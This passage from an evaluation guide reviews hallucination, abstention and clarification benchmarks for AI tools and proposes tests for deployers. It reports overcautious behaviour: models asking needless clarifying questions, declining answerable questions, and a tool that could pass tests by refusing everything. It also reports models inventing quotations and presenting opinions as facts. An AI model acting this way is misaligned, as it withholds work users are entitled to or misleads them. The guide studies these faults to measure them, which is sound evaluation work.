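A summary can get every figure right and still misrepresent its source. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied this problem using a task that journalists might face. They collected 300 documents, nearly all news articles and legal documents, about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google product that cites passages from uploaded files, five questions ranging from very broad to very specific. Each tool answered the questions using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

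One of the three researchers checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence. ChatGPT and Gemini each had errors in 40% of answers, and NotebookLM in 13%. Most errors were overstated interpretations, which took two main forms. The tools described a document's purpose or audience with no basis in the text, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented opinions as facts, such as stating a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attributing it to the senator.

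The paper's conclusion that the models did not invent facts is a little too strong, since the paper also mentions several fabricated quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym. Wrong numbers may have been rare because most of the questions were about arguments. We can't infer much from this result about how the same tools would handle a balance sheet.

The ranking of the tools is uncertain too. NotebookLM had errors in 2 of 15 answers and Gemini in 6 of 15. (The paper's results section swaps the totals for Gemini and ChatGPT, but its error counts match the totals in the methods section.) If the two tools were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. The 15 answers came from only five questions, and Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

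The study is more useful as a guide to what graders should look for. For every opinion, motive or description in an answer, the grader should find out who expresses it in the document and how confidently. The answer fails if it leaves out who said it or any doubt they expressed, and a search for names and figures would not catch these omissions.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara runs a leaderboard for the faithfulness of summaries, described in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Each model must summarise each article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the text and inferring nothing. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count towards the rate, but Vectara reports how many articles each model summarised.

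The original test used 1,000 articles, and over time the leading models' scores grew close together near the top. In late 2025 Vectara replaced it with a test that uses more than 7,700 articles, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long (very roughly 24,000 English words). The new articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals.

Hallucination rates rose sharply after Vectara changed the articles in its test, but the old and new rates are not comparable because Vectara also changed the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest new rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles led to more hallucinations.

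For a deployer, the leaderboard has several gaps:

- **Error types:** A wrong drug dose and a harmless inference both count as one hallucinated summary. The ban on inferring may also penalise models that tend to add analysis, which some users want.
- **Omissions:** The rate does not penalise a summary for leaving out the main finding, and a short, bland summary has fewer chances to contain an error. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which helps a little.
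- **Grader errors:** Vectara's announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for HHEM. If it wrongly flagged just 3% of sound summaries, those false alarms would account for nearly all of Flash-Lite's 3.3%.

Vectara also sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it benefits when buyers worry about high hallucination rates. Its published rates may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the articles are private. The leaderboard is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but people should then grade the shortlisted tools' summaries of the organisation's own documents.

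### The FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite makes it possible to compare a model's work on supplied documents with its work on other tasks. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

- **Grounding:** the model writes a long answer using only a supplied document.
- **Multimodal:** it answers questions about images.
- **Parametric:** it answers short factual questions closed-book.
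- **Search:** it answers harder questions with a search engine, which is the same for every model.

Each score is the percentage of answers that the automatic graders accepted as accurate. For the models below, the 95% margins on the individual parts are between 1.6 and 3.6 points.

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
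| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 49.4 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on supplied documents but differed by more than 20 points on closed-book questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on documents, but 13 points lower on closed-book questions and 20 points lower with search. Gemini 3 Pro's higher average would not have made it a better choice for summarising reports.

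The gap on closed-book questions is smaller if only wrong answers are counted. GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of those questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4%, which leaves about 31% wrong for GPT-5 and 22% for Gemini.

The grounding scores are less precise than their margins suggest. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, do the grading, and Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on 320 answers. The published percentages imply that people accepted 252 answers and rejected 68:

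| Grader | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |

The final score averages the two graders' scores. If the graders made mistakes at the same rate on every model, a model that never strayed from the document would score only about 78. Evasive answers also count as failures, even when everything in them is true. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0 therefore does not mean that it misreports documents in 31% of answers.

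The grounding questions exclude mathematics by design, so a good score is no evidence that a model can calculate a growth rate. The table dates from December 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. Google keeps the leaderboard open to new entries, so a buyer should check it for current scores and compare the scores for each part instead of the average.

### Labelling a faulty summary

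This invented example uses a ferry company's quarterly report:

| € thousand | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger revenue | 4,180 | 3,640 | 4,598 |
| Freight revenue | 1,250 | 1,310 | 1,200 |
| Total revenue | 5,430 | 4,950 | 5,798 |
| Fuel cost | 1,120 | 1,060 | 1,344 |

Below the table, the report adds that the finance director expects fuel costs to ease in the autumn if oil prices hold steady. A manager asks the tool to summarise the second quarter of 2026, and every sentence of the summary contains an error.

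| Summary | Label | How the check exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Total revenue was €5,978,000." | Copied wrongly | The figure is not in the table, and passenger and freight revenue add up to 5,798. |
| "Freight brought in €1,310,000." | Wrong period | The figure is in the table, but under Q1. |
| "Passenger revenue rose 9.1% on the year before." | Miscalculated | The increase of 418 is 10% of 4,180; the tool divided by 4,598. |
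| "Fuel cost €1.3 billion." | Wrong unit | The header says thousands, so the cost was €1.3 million. |
| "The ferries carried 212,000 passengers." | Invented | The report gives no passenger numbers, and no calculation produces one. |
| "Fuel costs will fall in the autumn." | Overstated interpretation | The report gives this as one person's expectation, with a condition. |

The first five go under "wrong number" in the profile. A script that looks for each figure in the report would flag the wrong total and the invented passenger count. It would pass the freight figure, because 1,310 is in the table, and it would catch the fuel cost only if it also read the header. It would flag the 9.1%, but it would also flag a correct 10%, since neither figure appears in the report. The script therefore works best for listing figures for a person to check.

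Arithmetic rules can catch more errors. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in financial statements, includes two rules that are easy to automate. The parts must add up to the subtotal, and a stated change must equal the difference between the two periods. In the ferry company's table, the first rule would catch the wrong total. The second, adapted to percentages, would reject the 9.1% but accept a correct 10%.

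Some of these errors are too rare in ordinary work to measure with a few hundred randomly chosen documents. The evaluator can add documents likely to cause them, such as accounts with a March year-end, tables with nine-month totals beside quarterly figures, and tables that state the unit only in a footnote. Results for these documents belong in a separate row, like those for other rare cases.

It also helps to change a few figures in copies of published reports before giving them to the tool. If the tool reports an original figure, it has probably relied on its training or a web search instead of the supplied document.

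## Testing what the tool does with unknown facts, ambiguous questions and false premises

A grader can check a citation or a figure because the question has an answer. Some questions have no answer that the tool could know, some have several, and some rest on a false premise. The tool should decline to answer the first kind, ask what the user meant by the second, and point out the mistake in the third. For example, if an employee asks for "the notice period" at a company with four kinds of contract, a single number is a poor answer even if it is right for one of them.

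Tests of this behaviour also need ordinary questions that the tool should simply answer. Without them, a tool could pass by declining every request, which avoids inventing facts, or by always asking a clarifying question, which avoids misreading requests.

### Unknown facts

*AA-Omniscience* measures what a model does with facts it may not know. Version 1 has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered them to be hard for leading models. Each has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The models have no search tool or documents. Their instructions are to give just the answer, or to make clear that they do not know it, because not answering is better than answering wrongly.

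Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and records an admission of ignorance as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the published measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

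conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when right answers outnumber wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested for the launch in November 2025. (How heavily to penalise a wrong answer is a separate decision, which depends on the use.)

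In the launch results below, the accuracy and conditional rates are published figures, and the rest follows from them:

| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% | 36% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 81% | 26% | 48% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 49% | 22% | 31% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 12% | 62% | 33% |
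| Wrong-answer share, ignoring partly correct answers | 56% | 58% | 46% |

Someone who acted on the answers from either Haiku or GPT-5 would have been misled slightly more than half the time, even though Haiku was three times as reliable by the conditional rate. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it gave fewer answers. Declining was still useful, since most guesses at those questions would presumably have been wrong. Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, because it answered nearly as many questions correctly as GPT-5 and guessed much less often.

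By December 2026 the best models did far better. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. Since its accuracy is 79%, it must get about 12% of the questions wrong, which gives a wrong-answer share of about 13%. Its conditional rate is about 57%, higher than that of Opus 4.1 a year earlier. It still guesses more often than not when it lacks the right answer, but it lacks the right answer much less often than Opus 4.1 did. Version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement.

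Neither of the two versions of Gemini 4 with the lowest conditional rate (4%) has one of the three highest net scores. The third-highest is 64, so neither version can have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Per 100 questions, each would give at most four wrong answers, compared with about 12 for Fable, but also at least 13 fewer right answers than Fable.

At launch, Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and engineering.

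An organisation can run its own tool on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that the public set is too small to break results down by field. If the tool works with the organisation's documents, a more useful test is to ask for facts that those documents do not contain, such as the headcount in a report that gives none, and to mix these questions with others that the documents do answer.

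A tool may decline a question it could have answered correctly, so an abstention is not always a success. To check, the evaluator can ask the declined questions again and tell the tool to guess. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave extra answers when told to guess, and about nine in ten of them were wrong, so it had missed few correct answers by declining.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

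A question can have several readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. A tool can list all three. Other questions lack a detail. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The tool has to ask for the weight or explain how to work out the dose. A question can also use a vague term. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classes a request to recommend a good film as lacking clear criteria. The tool could reasonably choose a standard and state it.

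A model could do well on AA-Omniscience and still guess badly at what people mean by an ambiguous question, because the test's questions were edited to remove ambiguity. An early draft of one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the final version specifies a Privy Council case from 2020.

### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions into six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. They made some of the questions by deleting the background before the final question in maths and science problems. Their main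 measure is how often a model abstained when it should have.

The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Larger Llama models abstained barely more often than smaller ones. No model was best on every set of questions. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not overall.

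Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it. Sometimes their written reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer did not.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence on reasoning is mixed. Fan and colleagues found that with reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often on short factual questions, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that reasoning could improve the code that models wrote from ambiguous requests but did not make them ask more questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it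 is not. A deployer therefore cannot rely on more reasoning to make a tool more cautious.

The grading in AbstentionBench is also coarse. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. It counts any expression of uncertainty as abstention, so a helpful list of possible interpretations of the question can score the same as "I don't know".

### What models do without instructions

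Most models answer ambiguous questions directly unless told otherwise. Su and Cardie put 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. The models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones.

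Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but do not show it. This overstates the ability of some of the models, which also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often, so a tool with document search may ask less than the same model without it.

Newer models also rarely respond with a clarifying question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each. One request was for a summary of an article in five bullet points that focus on its economic implications. The first vague version keeps these details but replaces the request for a summary with "work on this article", and the second also removes the details.

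| Share of requests on which the model asks | Task unclear, details kept | Task unclear, details removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The middle column is weak evidence of a fault, because most people would take a request for five bullet points on an article to mean a summary, and a clarifying question might seem unnecessary. The last column is more worrying, since "help me work on this article" could mean translating, editing or criticising it. But the test only records whether the tool asked or answered, so an answer that states its assumption still counts as a failure to ask.

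### Telling a tool to ask

The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, using a simulated user with a particular meaning in mind. If the model assumes a different meaning, the user corrects it. If the model asks a question, the user answers it when it is relevant and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgement.

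The table shows GPT-5.4's results on general-knowledge questions. The first four rows are averages per conversation, and the count of irrelevant questions gives less weight to those asked early.

| | No instruction | Told to clarify | Refined instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
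| Length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The plain instruction removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of conversations, and fewer conversations were free of faults. Dutta and colleagues wrote the refined instruction after using a coding agent to look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations. The refined instruction did better overall, although most of the wrong assumptions remained.

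The effect also depended on the task. The plain instruction raised the share of faultless conversations from 19.9% to 29.6% for requests to draw charts from a table, but cut it from 36.0% to 17.4% for database queries. An organisation that writes such an instruction should test it separately on each task.

Dutta and colleagues give a list of mistakes that is useful to graders. When the model guessed, it tended to choose the most prominent reading, such as the United States over the United Kingdom or a film over a radio programme, and it sometimes ignored a word such as "second". When it asked for clarification, it often asked the user to confirm something it had already inferred correctly, or asked about format when the content was unclear.

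*Ambig-DS* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that analyse data. When the instructions encouraged questions, the agents also asked many on fully specified tasks, mostly about style, facts already in the prompt, or matters outside the task. When the instructions discouraged questions, the agents often chose one interpretation of an ambiguous task without mentioning it.

### Whether models differ in kind

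In ordinary chat, models differ little because nearly all of them guess rather than ask for clarification. They differ more when a test gives them a reason to ask.

Luo and colleagues built 6,120 short conversations in which a model must either ask a clarifying question or answer. Each begins with an ambiguous request, and a simulated user then replies to a clarifying question in one of six ways. A precise reply supplies what is missing, so the model should answer. It should also answer if the user refuses to say more. After the other four kinds of reply, the model should generally ask again. These two models had almost the same average:

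| Correct decisions, by the user's reply | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 36.8% | 93.8% |
| Refuses to say more | 35.6% | 59.8% |
| Vague | 94.8% | 67.7% |
| Off the subject | 96.1% | 78.9% |
| Contradictory | 91.9% | 72.5% |
| Factually wrong | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| Average | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Claude kept asking for clarification after users had given a precise answer, and Qwen often answered while the request was still unclear. Both models are old, but the example shows that models can make different kinds of mistakes with ambiguous questions, as they do with citations and numbers.

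Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also differ in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper notes that Pu, Lee and Sehwag (2026), in *LHAW*, found a similar pattern with a different method, with GPT-5.2 asking too much and Gemini models too little. This agreement suggests that the difference is not just an accident of one test. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11%, though the two models differ in other ways too.

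Still, asking for clarification isn't necessarily a fixed trait of a model family. GPT-5.2 asked often as an agent, but its successor, GPT-5.4, hardly ever did in the chat test by Zhang and colleagues. The change from agent to chat probably explains at least part of that difference.

There is less evidence on listing several readings of an ambiguous question, though this may be the best response when there are only two or three. Su and Cardie have no category for it, and Dutta and colleagues treat a list as a series of guesses. A deployer who wants to know whether a tool does this will have to count these responses.

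Models rarely refused outright to answer ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie saw almost no refusals, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that abstained were usually right to do so. When models were too cautious in these tests, they mostly asked needless questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the extreme case in the test by Luo and colleagues, making the right decision only 14.5% of the time when the user had refused to give more information.

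A grader should give credit for a clarifying question only if the answer would resolve the ambiguity. *ClarEval* (2026) describes coding agents that ask "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details they need. ClarifyCodeBench found that Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than other models but often failed to ask about what was unclear.

### Whether "collapse" is a fair word

Testers can say that a model collapses on ambiguous or incomplete requests only if its accuracy is high on clear requests and much lower on unclear ones. A low rate of asking clarifying questions does not show such a fall, since most models rarely ask in the first place.

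Accuracy falls modestly when single questions are ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's experiment, average accuracy without supporting passages was 54% on clear questions and 46% on ambiguous ones. With supporting passages, it was 67% and 55%. Some of the gap could be due to harder subject matter in the ambiguous questions.

Models do worse when the details arrive gradually over a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Accuracy fell by 39%, according to Zhang and colleagues' account of the result. The models' aptitude, roughly how well they do in their better attempts, fell only slightly, but their results became much less consistent from one attempt to the next. In a follow-up with two models and 31 instructions, this happened even when the instruction came in just two pieces.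 The paper acknowledges that a user who reveals one piece at a time can seem unrealistic and adversarial.

Luo and colleagues describe a decline that gets steeper with every turn, but the results in their table are less uniform. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, collapsed from 87% correct decisions on the first turn to 51% on the second and 21% on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 56% and then recovered to 67%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89% to 64% and then recovered to 80%. The third turn also includes only the four difficult kinds of user, so a model that tends to answer early will do badly there regardless of how well it follows a conversation.

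A wrong guess can also often be corrected. GPT-5.4's final accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed between 60% and 66% under every strategy that Dutta and colleagues tried, because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption. The dog's owner might not notice a wrong assumption. It is more informative to report how often a tool's first answer rests on a wrong assumption, and how much its results vary between runs when the details arrive late, than to say that the tool collapses.

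### False premises and invented things

A question can be about something that does not exist, or it can contain a false assumption about something real. Testers often use invented names because they are easy to produce and any specific answer about them must be wrong. A side experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that testing only with invented names makes a tool look more careful than it is.

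The test used 350 short questions in five fields. In art and research, it used the same wording to ask about invented works and real but obscure ones, which were either pieces by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented works and gave more false answers about the real ones.

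Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure work leaves some trace in the training text, enough to prompt a model to guess but not enough for it to guess correctly, while an invented work usually leaves none. Bang and colleagues also found that models are fairly good at recognising names that do not exist. Another possible explanation is that invented titles sound made up, as the name "Mount Everbriar" does in the geography questions.

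Each group in the experiment has only 50 questions, so one model's abstention rate could be off by as much as 14 percentage points. The questions on geography, history and science mix obscure facts with invented ones, so they cannot confirm the pattern in other fields. Including both types in a test is still sensible. A law firm would use real but rarely cited judgments as well as fictitious ones. Some of the fictitious items should be plausible mistakes, such as a real case with the wrong year, because staff are more likely to misremember a name than to make one up.

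A false premise about something real needs a different response. Suppose an employee asks why the board rejected the 2025 bonus scheme, when it actually approved it. The tool should say that the board approved the scheme. The reply "I could not find the reasons" contains no false statement, but it leaves the employee believing the board rejected the scheme. AbstentionBench would count either reply as a success, so a deployer's own test should record whether the tool corrects the premise, declines to answer without correcting it, or accepts it and invents reasons. The second and third outcomes are both failures, though only the third is a hallucination.

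### A paired test

The evaluator should pair each ambiguous question with a clear version, because an instruction to ask clarifying questions can make a tool ask more about everything. Zhang and colleagues showed the need for this comparison by testing Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with no special instruction, with a prompt that encouraged it to ask, and after further training on when and what to ask.

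| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks on vague requests | Asks on complete requests | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4 |
| Prompt to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 4.4 |
| Further training | 91.2% | 5.2% | 86.0 |

The prompted model asked almost as often when nothing was missing as it did on vague requests without details, so the first column of figures alone would wrongly suggest that the prompt had solved nearly half the problem. On vague requests that kept their details, the prompted model asked less often (38.4%) than on complete requests. *CLEAT* (2026), which also tests requests that do and don't need a question, likewise found that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially in how well they judge when a question is necessary.

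The trained model's result is impressive, but its training and test requests came from the same source. On the ambiguous general-knowledge questions in AmbigQA, which it had not trained on, the model asked for clarification only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1% before training. So even if a vendor claims that its model has learned to ask, the buyer still needs to test it on their own requests.

The pairs can come from ordinary work. The evaluator takes a clear request and removes or alters one thing, or takes an unclear request from the logs and uses the later messages to write the clear version. These pairs are invented:

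| Problem | Flawed version | Clear version |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "Summarise the Harper report." (There are two.) | "Summarise the Harper report on pensions from March 2026." |
| Missing detail | "How much notice do I have to give?" | "How much notice does a permanent employee in Dublin have to give after probation?" |
| Vague term | "Which large customers are paying late?" | "Which customers who spent over €100,000 last year have an invoice more than 30 days overdue?" |
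| False premise | "Why did the board reject the 2025 bonus scheme?" | "Why did the board approve the 2025 bonus scheme?" |

A tool should answer without asking for missing information if that information would not change the answer. To test which gaps matter, Pu and colleagues remove goals, constraints, inputs or context from tasks, then run agents on the incomplete versions to see whether the results differ. They label each gap as critical to the outcome, a source of differing results, or harmless. A simpler option for a deployer is to have two people who know the work decide whether the missing information would change the answer.

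The test then has five steps:

1. Prepare about 100 pairs in which the flaw matters, spread across the problems that occur in the organisation's requests.
2. Run the two versions in separate conversations, so that the clear version cannot reveal what the other one meant.
3. Label each first response as a silent guess, an answer with a stated assumption, a list of readings, a specific question, a general request for details, a correction of the premise, or a refusal.
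4. When the tool asks, give it a prepared reply and record whether it then answers, asks the same thing again or moves on to something irrelevant. In a few conversations, tell it to go ahead without the information.
5. Count two errors. A missed clarification is a flawed version that the tool answers without revealing the problem. Needless asking is a clear version on which it asks or declines.

The code book defines how to score borderline cases. An answer that states its assumption is not a missed clarification if the user can easily see and correct the assumption. For a question about a drug dose, the evaluator may want to require the tool to ask for clarification instead. A general request for details, or a refusal that does not explain what is wrong, should not count as a missed clarification, but it belongs in a separate tally because it leaves the user to find the problem.

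Suppose a tool misses 30 of the 100 flawed versions and needlessly asks about 8 of the 100 clear ones. With 100 pairs, the 95% ranges are about 22% to 40% for missed clarifications and 4% to 15% for needless questions. If one request in ten is flawed in ordinary use, 1,000 requests would produce about 30 missed clarifications and 72 needless questions. If half are flawed, they would produce about 150 missed clarifications and 40 needless questions. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked important information, but the share in an accounts department could be much lower. The evaluator can estimate the share of flawed requests by having two people read a few hundred requests from the logs.

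## Whether a profile holds across tasks, wordings, runs and versions

An evaluator usually tests a tool on a few hundred questions, each worded one way and run once. Staff then ask other questions in their own words, and soon use a newer version of the tool. A profile can guide a deployment decision only if its error rates stay similar despite these changes. Several studies have repeated measurements of models' overall error rates, but few have done so for individual error types, which a single score doesn't show.

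### From one task to another

*HALoGEN*, which dates from January 2025, covers an unusually wide range of tasks, with 14 models, 10,923 prompts of nine kinds and about 150,000 answers. In six kinds of task the model should answer. In the other three it should decline, for example when a prompt asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lifetimes did not overlap. Software splits each answer into claims and checks them against a reference, such as the official index of Python packages. The table shows the average share of claims that failed the check, for three of the models on the six answering tasks:

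| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | RedPajama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming code packages | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Summarising news articles | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Simplifying a text | 5% | 8% | 37% |
| Writing biographies | 13% | 35% | 68% |
| Counting and listing items | 63% | 69% | 86% |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | 86% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-4 averages 29% over the six tasks, which is not close to its rate on any of them. These models are old and their rates are out of date, but the way the rankings change between tasks is still informative.

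A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The published scores for all 14 models also count a failure to answer against the model. Their rank correlation is 0.93 between summarising and simplifying, which both involve rewriting a supplied text. It is 0.73 between summarising and writing biographies, and −0.45 between summarising and answering yes-or-no questions.

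The negative figure may come from the design of the questions. The yes-or-no task has three sets of questions, on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The right answer is "yes" to every question in the first set and "no" to every question in the other two, so a model that always said "no" would get every question in those two sets right without working anything out. RedPajama 3B, the best of the 14 models on this task, may have benefited from a tendency to say "no". An evaluator can avoid this problem by mixing questions whose right answer is "yes" with questions whose right answer is "no".

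Larger Llama models hallucinated less than smaller ones on four of the six answering tasks, but size did not make them better at declining. One of the declining tasks asked for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". The smallest Llama 2 model answered 50% of these prompts instead of declining, the middle one 95% and the largest 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues later found much the same with AbstentionBench. Knowing more and declining when necessary therefore look like separate traits, and a profile should measure both.

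### The case for one general score

If models that make fewer errors on one test also make fewer on the next, a buyer could skip the profile and rely on a good general score. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The researchers used a model to write new factual questions from Wikipedia passages, checked that the passages supported the answers, and kept the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. They then compared the resulting model ranking with the ranking from their existing leaderboard, which combines three older tests.

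The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with SimpleQA and 0.80 with TriviaQA, both tests of factual recall. GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o held the top four places on both the leaderboard and the new test. Models moved 3.5 places on average and nine at most. Many of these moves mean little because the scores were close. Grok 4, for example, rose from 17th to ninth of 24, where it was only 2.2 points behind GPT-5 in first place.

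A correlation of 0.84 is high for two tests with different questions. Deniz and colleagues generated the new test three times and compared the resulting model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between the three versions was about 0.74. Tau between SimpleQA and the new test was 0.70, so SimpleQA predicted the new ranking almost as well as another version of the new test would have.

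Model size also had a strong effect here. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of wrong answers fell from 54% with 1 billion parameters to 26% with 4 billion, 17% with 12 billion and 14% with 27 billion.

These results all concern short factual questions without documents. The new ranking's correlation with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was only 0.41. The paper's safety results also show that a combined score can hide a stable pattern. The leaderboard's overall safety score, an average of nine tests, was unrelated to the ranking on new harmful prompts (tau of −0.02). Seven of the nine tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and their average correlated with the new ranking at 0.67. The other two measured whether the output contained harmful language, and models that refused often did badly on them. A hallucination total that mixes wrong answers with other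 errors, such as needless questions, could lose its predictive value in the same way.

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, scored 37 models separately on avoiding factual errors and on faithfulness to instructions and context. The two sets of published scores have a correlation of about 0.63, so one accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness but 49 for facts, while Grok 4 scored 80 and 71.

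Some of the remaining variation is probably noise. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of four, as it would be if the test had only 25 items. With 25 items, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The faithfulness score also measures more than hallucination, since a model loses points for breaking a format or leaving out something the user asked for.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, divide hallucinations more finely. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks and used software to score nine types of hallucination and seven kinds of imagination. Their main analysis correlates the hallucination types with the kinds of imagination, not with one another, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether the types occur together. Models better at drawing analogies were much less likely to transfer a false feature from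 one thing to the other (correlation −0.72) and slightly more likely to add unsupported details (+0.27).

Those two figures limit how closely the two error types can be related. If a skill has correlations *a* and *b* with two error types, the types' correlation with each other cannot exceed:

ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

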